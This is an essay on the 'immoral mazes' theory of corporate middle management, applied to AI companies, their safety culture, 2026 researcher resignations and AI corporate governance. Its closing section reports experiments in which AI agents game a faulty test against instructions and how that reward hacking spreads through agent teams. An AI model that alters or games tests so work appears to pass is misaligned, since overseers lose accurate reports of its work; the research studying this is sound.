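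That calculation assumes that news reaches the chief executive only through the chain of command. When Jeff Bezos ran Amazon, he used to forward customers' complaints to executives with only a question mark added. One new employee received such a complaint, through his boss, about how long it took to find a certain type of screw. Sampling like this can't keep a chief executive fully informed, but it can show that the official reports omit something.

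### Restaurants and competition

Economists normally expect competition to punish a firm whose managers waste their time on politics. One critic made this argument against Mowshowitz, pointing out that restaurants compete fiercely and generally aren't mazes. Google and Microsoft, the critic argued, can survive internal politics because patents and copyright protect their profits. On this view, Mowshowitz's cure of weakening competition would make the problem worse by giving managers more room to play politics.

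Mowshowitz replied that he had never proposed reducing competition between firms, and that the harmful rivalry was among managers inside a firm. This is a good distinction because either kind of competition can exist without the other. Vice-presidents can compete for one job at a company with no serious competitor, and cooks can get along at a restaurant that has to compete for every customer.

Another reader, who had worked at two restaurants and a smoothie shop, thought restaurants avoided becoming mazes because they are small and flat. The critic answered that if big firms turn into mazes and mazes can't survive competition, then firms in competitive industries have to stay small. Restaurants can't settle the dispute because they are small and also face competition. Large restaurant chains would be a better test, since they have many levels of hierarchy and many competitors.

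The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The former restaurant worker was willing to bet that firms are less mazelike in more competitive industries, but doubted that any realistic amount of competition would eliminate mazes, just as natural selection doesn't rid animals of parasites. Mowshowitz also relies on competition to replace old mazes with new organizations. So the claim that competition doesn't cure mazes holds up only in a weak form. Competition may not reform a maze, but it can eventually put it out of business unless its market is protected.

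Another objection concerned the term "super-perfect competition", which applies only if something traps people who would rather leave. One reader argued that a manager's connections are a reason to prefer staying, not a trap, so managers who stay for them are competing in the ordinary way for something they value. Mowshowitz had explained why managers don't quit partly by saying that, after years in a maze, many have no idea how to do object-level work or get paid for it. That would make leaving hard, but it doesn't show that they regret staying. The theory's stronger claim, that managers lose by taking part, depends on their having misjudged the bargain when they entered.

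### Whether mazes are increasing

Abram Demski's *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* (2020) questions Mowshowitz's historical account. Demski, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, thinks that American conformity peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, when large companies dominated and the loyal "company man" was the ideal. Since then, people have changed jobs more often, start-ups have become fashionable, and the internet has helped small producers in music and other media. These changes should have weakened mazes. Demski suggests that the damage may already have been done and may be slowly getting worse, or that growing regulation may outweigh the other changes. He also accepts that Mowshowitz may be wrong.

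One reader replied to Demski that start-ups employ few people and tend to become mazes if they succeed. The reader's more interesting point was that before about 1970, companies usually promoted managers from within, so even middle managers remembered doing the hands-on work. Later, companies increasingly hired people with business degrees who moved between industries and had never made the product. These managers share a culture with one another but little with the workers, and they carry their habits from firm to firm.

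Demski thought this was a significant point, but noticed that job changes have opposite effects in the theory. A manager who can easily move can escape a toxic employer, which makes super-perfect competition less plausible. The same manager can also leave before he is held responsible for his mistakes. Demski concluded that he couldn't predict the trend from his models without knowing which effect is bigger. The career-class argument could at least be tested by comparing firms that promote from within with similar firms that hire managers from outside.

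Neither side in the discussion with Demski had firm figures. The reader who raised the point about careers recalled statistics showing that the largest corporations employ a growing share of the population, but couldn't find a data set that confirmed it. Even if that share is growing, a bigger firm doesn't necessarily have more layers of management or become more mazelike.

Mowshowitz thinks mazes are kept in check when new companies replace old ones, and there is some evidence of this replacement. Another of Demski's readers looked up the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and found that 11 of them, making up 44 percent of its value, had started after 1975. That is a lot of turnover at the top of the economy, though it doesn't show that the newcomers were any less mazelike. So far, Mowshowitz's claim of a general rise in mazes rests mostly on impressions.

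### Rival explanations

Other theories explain much of the same behavior differently. *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, is about rulers who want to stay in power. As Demski summarizes it, the number of supporters a ruler has to satisfy matters most. A dictator who depends on a handful of people can buy them off with private rewards, while a leader who depends on millions does better by providing things that benefit everyone.

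The *Handbook* and Mowshowitz disagree most clearly about democratic governments with deep bureaucracies. The *Handbook* implies that such a government should serve people fairly well, because its leader answers to voters. Mowshowitz's theory predicts that the bureaucracy's middle levels will do much the same damage as they would anywhere else. The two also disagree about motives. The *Handbook* assumes that people follow their real incentives, while Mowshowitz thinks ambitious managers are making a terrible bargain. Demski finds the *Handbook*'s model clearer and more precise, and it has the advantage that an outsider can often count the supporters a leader needs.

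Venkatesh Rao's *The Gervais Principle* divides a company into three groups. Ambitious "sociopaths" run it, "losers" at the bottom work for their pay and have few illusions, and the "clueless" in the middle believe what their bosses tell them. Mowshowitz considers this fully compatible with his own account, but his middle managers know they are competing and sacrifice everything to win, while Rao's are loyal and deceived. Jackall's managers don't seem deceived, since they could explain in detail why they thought Brady had been a fool to speak up.

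Wentworth starts from research on dominance in animals. In one experiment, researchers moved eleven male rhesus monkeys one at a time into an established group, and only two ended up outranking any existing member. Human newcomers tend to start near the bottom too, so the easiest way for a manager to gain status is to hire more people. Wentworth argues that managers will therefore expand their departments until the budget runs out, mostly without admitting to themselves why. Companies with large profits and little competition can keep this up for a long time. He says he is not very confident in the model.

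His readers offered a simpler reason for large payrolls. If a company has a billion users, each worth 25 cents a year, an employee who costs $250,000 pays for himself by bringing in a million more, an increase of 0.1 percent. A job that would be absurd in a small firm can therefore be profitable in a huge one, even if the person doing it thinks it is pointless. This explains some of the apparent waste, but not why managers hide bad news or punish dissent.

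Wentworth and Mowshowitz also make different predictions about when managers will cut staff. If managers mainly want more people beneath them, they should resist layoffs unless money is short. If they mainly want to rise, they will cut staff whenever it makes their figures look good to their superiors. Jackall's evidence fits the second motive better. Covenant's new chief executive began firing heavily before the recession, and the managers who milked their plants were willing to shrink what they controlled if it helped them get promoted.

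## Does the theory explain failures at AI companies and AI safety organizations?

Arnold wrote his version of the theory partly as a warning to people working on AI safety, many of whom told him that they obviously needed to hire more. In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, he argued that most groups working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, "cannot afford to become mazes". Alignment researchers often can't tell whether they are making progress, whereas a widget company eventually finds out whether its widgets sell. Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. He thought growth would damage such a group's ability to think, which he considered one of its scarcest resources. He had no objection to large organizations that do fairly simple things at scale.

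Arnold's direct evidence from this world is thin. At one organization in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much AI safety work, a manager of office logistics asked colleagues to raise problems privately because open discussion would have looked bad to the manager's own boss. This does show someone hiding bad news from a superior, but the organization eventually let the manager go, though it took several months. In another case, an alignment researcher changed employers and found it hard to get the new colleagues to say clearly what they meant. Arnold doubted that middle management had caused this.

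### Whether an AI company could stop

Arnold made a more specific argument in March 2023, in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*. The title refers to a family of plans for building powerful AI safely. In these plans, a company builds a weak system, uses it to work out how to control a stronger one, and repeats the process while other AI systems monitor for signs of deception. Arnold set aside whether this would work technically and pointed out that it also assumes the company will follow its own safety rules every time and stop indefinitely if the next system looks too dangerous.

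Arnold gave several reasons to doubt that a company would do this. Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. Signs of danger may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan. During a pause, managers have to find work for everyone, and staff who fear layoffs will press them to start again. Researchers who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a less careful competitor. Arnold thought AI companies ranked these problems among their top seven priorities, when they needed to be among the top three. He admitted he might not be able to persuade anyone, because the claim rested on his own decade of trying to change how groups behave.

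Arnold compared AI companies with high reliability organizations, which do dangerous, complex work with very few serious failures. The standard examples are nuclear power plants, airports and nuclear aircraft carriers. Hospitals have tried to copy them, and Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious accidents over about eight years. Arnold did not know exactly what Genesis's measure meant and was unsure whether to believe such claims. But if they were true, he argued, an AI company should start immediately, since hospitals get much clearer feedback than AI developers and some people expected human-level AI within eight years.

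The aircraft carrier is hard to explain for anyone who blames organizational failures on hierarchy, because it belongs to a navy with many ranks and a long chain of command.

Arnold thought laboratories that study dangerous germs might be a better comparison. Someone who had worked in one told him that staff made as little effort on safety as they could get away with, while leaders argued for the least demanding safety category they could justify. Arnold concluded that such precautions were inadequate, partly because he thought it fairly likely that a lab leak had caused the COVID pandemic, which is disputed. His source's story is about the conflict between safety and speed, which would exist even in a lab with ten people. Most of his reasons why an AI company might fail to pause would also apply to a small company. They make a good case that safety plans depend on the company's culture,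 but they don't show that layers of management are the main threat to that culture.

Arnold advised founders to stay small until they were confident in their culture and had a plan for preserving it as they grew. He told people at large companies to improve communication between departments and between levels of hierarchy, and he recommended a post from Mowshowitz's original series, *Protecting Large Projects Against Mazedom* (2020). In that post, Mowshowitz assumes that a project needs a big organization and offers nine ways to limit the damage.

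Some of these repeat his general advice to keep the hierarchy flat and hire carefully, while others are more specific to large projects. He tells leaders to treat each new person or activity as a greater burden the larger the group is, and to turn anything that can run independently into a separate organization. He also says they should keep people responsible for the same area for a long time, which would stop managers from escaping their mistakes as Jackall's managers did. He warns against relying on hard numbers for promotions. If a manager's colleagues can influence the numbers, politics will determine them, and if they can't, nobody has a reason to care about those colleagues.

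He also advises against taking money from mazes. The leading AI companies would find that hard to follow, since OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for funding, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon.

Mowshowitz now writes prolifically about AI, but he seems rarely, if ever, to have called Google, OpenAI or Anthropic a maze in 2025 or 2026. When Arnold criticized Anthropic by name in March 2025, one of his main concerns was that its alignment team would need to be very good at what he called "technical philosophy" to get safely from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. So the theory's originators have mostly warned AI companies in general terms, and have not shown that any of them became a maze.

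### The costs of staying small

In June 2023, a researcher whose own nonprofit had two people argued that effective altruism had too many tiny organizations. A large organization can quickly move the right people onto a new project, as Jeff Bezos did when Amazon built the first version of Prime in under two months. In a small one, an employee who wants to try different work usually has to quit and apply elsewhere. Every small group also has to work out its own accounting, payments and legal affairs, often without anyone who is good at them.

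The researcher's point about shutting down is directly relevant to Arnold's worry about pausing. A large organization can end a project and give its staff other work, but a small nonprofit with a single mission would have to close and lay everyone off. Its leaders therefore become very good at finding reasons to continue. Some of these nonprofits survive for years on very little money after many of their staff have left or lost confidence.

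The researcher also doubted that small organizations do away with middle management. Someone still has to coordinate the work, and among many small nonprofits, boards and funders do it. Board members are usually part-time and unpaid, and hardly anyone checks what they do. A funder who mostly reads applications from dozens of groups may be further from the actual work than a manager in the same office.

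The team that runs LessWrong is a contrasting example. A few years after they relaunched the site, their leader decided that the community's main need was no longer online. All but one of the five or six team members switched to in-person projects, and they later created an event venue. The person who stayed with the website guessed that an organization of 40 engineers could not have made the change, and also thought that a group loses something once it reaches ten or twelve people, because it can no longer hold one meeting where everybody takes part. But keeping the team flat takes up much of the leader's time and can make him a bottleneck.

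These are insiders' opinions, and both sides could be right. A small team can change direction easily but may find it hard to shut down. A large organization can shut down a project, though it may struggle to change direction as a whole. An AI company that had to pause would need to stop some of its work without losing the people who do it, which favors a larger organization than Arnold's advice suggests.

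### Two researchers who left in 2026

Two safety researchers who left leading AI companies in 2026 published their reasons, which allows a rough test of the theory. If these companies had become mazes, people who worked there might describe bad news failing to reach the leaders, or colleagues getting promoted for looking good. If the leaders instead knew the facts and gave in to commercial or government pressure, the theory isn't needed to explain what happened.

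Mrinank Sharma, whose last day at Anthropic was 9 February, wrote in his resignation letter, published in *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". That could describe a maze, but Sharma had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, and he praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. He does not say where the pressures came from, and he mentions neither promotions nor distorted reports. He had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them on transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. Without those documents, readers can't tell from his letter whether Anthropic was a maze or a company under ordinary commercial pressure.

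Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a much fuller account. Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their systems for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labeled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

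Turner tried to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes writing a 25-page proposal to rule out using the company's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and to create a seven-person body to review defense contracts. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply to his first message. When he tried again, one sent him to subordinates, who seemed excited by the proposal but told him he would not hear back for months. In late April, news broke that Google had signed a deal for "any lawful government purpose", and Turner left.

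The proposal stalled among senior staff after the chief executive had asked for an evaluation, which sounds like something Jackall would describe. But Turner doesn't know why it stalled and allows that there may have been a legitimate reason. He also says senior managers assured him for weeks that the leadership would never sign such a deal. They were wrong, but his account doesn't show whether anyone had misled them.

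The theory fits the top leaders less well, because they could easily have known about the objections. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI contracts. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration is part of why powerful people did not do more. In his summary, he writes that pledges of conscience "often vaporize on contact with power". His essay doesn't cover whom Google promotes, so it can't be used to test that part of the theory.

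The contract is a closer match for Jackall's findings. It gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and the company normally couldn't see how the military uses its AI on classified systems. Turner points out that nobody will call Google to report that its AI helped bomb people, so employees with ethical concerns will never get an uncomfortable warning. The bosses Jackall studied avoided guilty knowledge by leaving the details to subordinates. At Google, however, the ignorance comes from a powerful customer's demand for secrecy, and even a company with only three levels of hierarchy could have signed the same contract.

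Google was also able to refuse military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes.

Turner had a similar disappointment with a far smaller organization. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024, announced at its February conference that it would poll its members about supporting Anthropic, but Turner says it never held the poll. He had made his request in person to Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who chairs its steering committee, so no chain of managers could have distorted it. Turner accepts that there was little time before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, but Google did not sign for another two months. This is Turner's account, and he warns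 readers that they can't verify what he says about private conversations. If he is right, the association failed to keep a public commitment for reasons unrelated to levels of management.

### Amoral drift

A 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, offers a rival explanation of why AI companies abandon their principles. The term "amoral drift" comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe public companies' tendency to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. A board that wants to stay in control will therefore start polluting before a bidder appears.

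OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their missions by limiting the power of shareholders. The chapter argues that they should have guarded instead against "superstakeholders", the employees and big technology companies to whom they gave large stakes in their future profits. These groups can cripple a company by walking away, whereas ordinary shareholders can only wait for their shares to rise.

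The chapter's main example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him were soon gone. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A few months later, they could sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter concedes that outsiders may never fully understand what happened, and some employees may simply have thought the board was wrong.

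This explanation doesn't require middle managers or distorted reports. The employees acted openly, and the board gave in because it could not run OpenAI without them. Amoral drift therefore explains the crisis better than a moral maze does, even if money was only one of the employees' motives.

The theory has more trouble explaining the events of 2026. The chapter expected Anthropic to drift toward profit too, but Anthropic risked a great deal of business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. At Google, hundreds of employees opposed a deal that their company wanted. Turner was trying to use the same power that the chapter describes. He thought Google could ignore 100 ordinary engineers quitting but not a few stars, especially Dean, who helps lead its Gemini AI project. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Indispensable employees can evidently push a company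 toward or away from its principles, depending on what they want and whether they are willing to use their power.

### When AI systems manage other AI systems

In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition* (May 2023), Vojta Kovarik asked whether AI systems might develop the same problems as human managers. He started with job applications, where one AI system might write a cover letter and another screen it. Researchers might likewise use AI to write grant proposals that other researchers use AI to review. He expected companies to build longer chains of this kind, giving vaguely specified tasks to systems that nobody fully understands, with little feedback on the overall result. He conjectured that these chains would decay much as Arnold's layers of managers do. Kovarik had never worked for a large corporation, and he left open which of Arnold's assumptions would hold for AI.

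Arnold thought the question was important but doubted that his own hypothesis was the place to start. He expected AI managers' problems to be so much stranger than human managers' that it would be better to study them afresh. He may be right, since an AI manager might not run out of time for meetings, so it could supervise far more workers, and an organization might need fewer levels of management. AI systems also don't compete for promotion the way people do, but a company that keeps using whichever systems produce the most impressive reports could end up selecting for similar behavior.

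Experiments have begun to show how bad habits spread within teams of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report that it couldn't complete the task as specified. It could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

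When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents shown them still cheated.

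Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Vaid told one group of agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams with an empty record and weren't told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. This looks like Goodhart's law, since the first group knew which measure determined whether their code was accepted.

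Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. After three rounds, the share of agents that cheated was 30 percent when honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent when they posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective after the system had approved a cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not labeled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record marked it as accepted.

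The habit did not always last. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Behavior also differed greatly between models. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Apart from the reviewer, these agents were all peers. They did not pass reports up a chain or compete for promotion, so the experiments test imitation and the effect of approval but not Kovarik's conjecture about layers. Mowshowitz's theory relies on selection for ambition, and the experiments show that cheating can spread through a group without it.
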